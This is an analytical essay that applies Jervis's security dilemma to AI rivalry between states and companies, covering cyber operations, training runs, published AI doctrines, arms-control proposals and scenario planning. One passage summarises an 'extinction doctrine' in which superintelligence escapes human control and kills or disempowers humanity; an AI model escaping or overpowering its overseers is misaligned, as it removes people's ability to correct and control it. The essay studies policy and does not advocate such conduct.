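Two states that want only to be left alone can still end up in an arms race. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines the dilemma as the fact that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. But Britain needed a navy to protect its trade, and the same navy could cut off Germany's.

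The severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attacking is easier than defending. Suppose a state can offset each dollar of its rival's forces with 50 cents of its own. If one side adds $100 million, the other responds with $50 million, the first with $25 million, and so on, until total added spending levels off at about $200 million. If offsetting a dollar takes two dollars, the responses are $200 million, $400 million and $800 million, and spending keeps growing. Jervis treats separately the question of whether it is better to strike first or to wait, which matters most in a crisis.

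The other variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can choose to buy only defensive weapons, and an aggressor reveals its intentions by buying offensive ones. Combining the two variables gives four worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look the same** | World 1: "doubly dangerous". Peaceful states have to act like aggressors. | World 2: the dilemma exists, but both sides can often be safe. Most of history is closest to this. |
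| **Weapons look different** | World 3: no dilemma, but attack is possible. States get some warning. | World 4: "doubly stable". Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons. |

Jervis illustrates Worlds 3 and 4 with submarine-launched nuclear missiles, which are poor at destroying other submarines and so are mainly useful for retaliation. If both superpowers relied on these missiles, they would be in World 4 as long as neither could find the other's submarines, and in World 3 if each could find the other's.

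Europe before 1914 came close to World 1, but only because its leaders wrongly believed a quick attack would win. Each side hurried to mobilise first, even though trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, they would have been in World 4.

### Where AI fits

AI-enabled cyber operations belong in the top row. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software helps the bank fix it and a thief exploit it. A spy who breaks into a power grid's computers to gather information could later shut the grid down.

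It is much less clear which column they belong in. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to fix all the important ones and get every customer to install the updates. But a software company can run AI over its own source code before release, which outsiders usually can't. The historical evidence also favours attackers less than people often assume. Rebecca Slayton estimated in 2017 that Stuxnet, the operation that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran.

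Experts disagree partly because they have different targets in mind. A hospital with ten-year-old software may be in World 1 while a large cloud company is in World 2. Nuclear forces are a special case. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that decoys, random movements and systems cut off from the internet would protect them, and that an attacker could never test its plan in the real world. He worries more about AI helping small groups make weapons of mass destruction. Mueller, another contributor, puts more weight on what leaders believe.

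AI training runs are in the top row too, because the same run can make a model better at both medicine and hacking. Their column depends on what the finished model will be able to do, which even its developer may not know. Attacking a data centre during a run is also easier than containing the finished model, which favours striking early. Leaders are in World 1 if they think the finished model would let a rival disarm them, and more likely in World 2 if they expect it mainly to improve office work and software security.

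The security dilemma may not fully explain the rivalry between the United States and China, however. In *Introduction*, an essay on Jervis's influence, Gavin recalls being stunned by Jervis's argument that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War. If the two countries also want incompatible things, over Taiwan for instance, safer technology would make war less likely but would not end their rivalry.

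### Three beliefs about AI

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sorts published statements by researchers, company leaders and others into three groups. Those who hold the dominance doctrine expect the first country or company with superintelligence to be able to defeat everybody else easily. Those who hold the extinction doctrine also expect superintelligence soon, but think it will escape human control and probably kill or permanently disempower humanity. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of people's work without overturning the balance of power.

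Each doctrine would lead a government to see a rival's training run differently. A government that believed in dominance would place the run in Jervis's World 1. One that believed in replacement would see it as an ordinary technological contest. One that expected extinction would also fear its own run. Jervis's table doesn't cover that fear because ordinary weapons stay under their owners' control.

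*The three main doctrines* warns that this mixture could produce an unmanaged race. Some people will treat AI as winner-take-all, others will see no need for nuclear-style diplomacy, and the truth may become clear too late. This is plausible, but the paper argues for the link between beliefs and state behaviour without measuring it. It classifies mostly experts and executives, not governments, and acknowledges that many of them hedge. The signs of government interest it cites, such as Vice President Vance's commitment to American AI dominance and a Chinese investment of one trillion yuan in AI and robotics, fit the replacement doctrine about as well as the dominance doctrine.

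RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise is more direct evidence, because the policies players recommended depended on their beliefs about AGI. A useful scenario could give American and Chinese officials different beliefs. If the Americans believed in dominance and the Chinese in replacement, the Chinese might see no economic reason for an American crash programme and conclude that its purpose was to attack them.

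### Finding the theory in a scenario

A scenario's theory of international relations is often contained in a single sentence about what one side will do next. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* describes a future in which the United States pulls decisively ahead and then offers China a deal. *The three main doctrines* quotes the series' realist prediction that China and other adversaries will "know their only option is to come to the table". In this scenario, the balance of power alone produces the deal, regardless of Chinese politics.

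A power transition theorist would doubt that sentence because of the risk of preventive war, which Aschenbrenner mentions and hopes an early offer would avert. In the next, less realist step of his scenario, the United States guarantees not to interfere in its adversaries' affairs. A realist would ask what could make such a dominant country keep its word. A planner could test the scenario by replacing the quoted sentence with a Chinese refusal and checking whether American policy still works.

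The "AI cartel" that Vaynman and Volpe propose in the collection by Kreps and colleagues is a good institutionalist example, although it is a proposal rather than a finished scenario. They think ordinary arms control would fail because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to examine both military and commercial secrets. In Jervis's terms, marking military systems with watermarks or distinct hardware would move AI from the top row of his table to the bottom row.

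The claim in the editors' summary that "rivals have a shared interest" in keeping military AI verifiable is institutionalist. If that is true, the remaining problems are about standards and monitoring. A realist would expect each country to label its weaker systems and hide its best ones, since enemies can also use labels to identify targets. The planner should therefore write a second version of the scenario in which both governments join and cheat.

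### When companies hold the capability

All these theories treat states as the main actors, but a handful of companies build the most capable models. Wendt compares states to people and concedes that the comparison is only suggestive. The comparison fits AI especially poorly, because a company can delay a training run or publish a model's weights without any government decision.

Two-level games account for this best. If labour unions withhold the cooperation that an international loan agreement needs, Putnam counts that as a failure to ratify it. A developer that refused to admit inspectors could wreck an AI agreement in the same way. Vaynman and Volpe's cartel would also give companies commercial reasons to join. Governments would pay more for compliant systems, keep other suppliers out of valuable markets and help with the costs. Those rewards might satisfy a maker of military drones,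 but they could look small to a company that expected to build superintelligence.

Realists can answer that a government will take control once its survival is at stake. This is convincing about war, since no AI company has an army, but less so about the years before a crisis, when companies decide how fast to go and what precautions to take. A government's ability to step in during those years depends on its regulatory capacity, which a strict realist would leave out of the scenario set.
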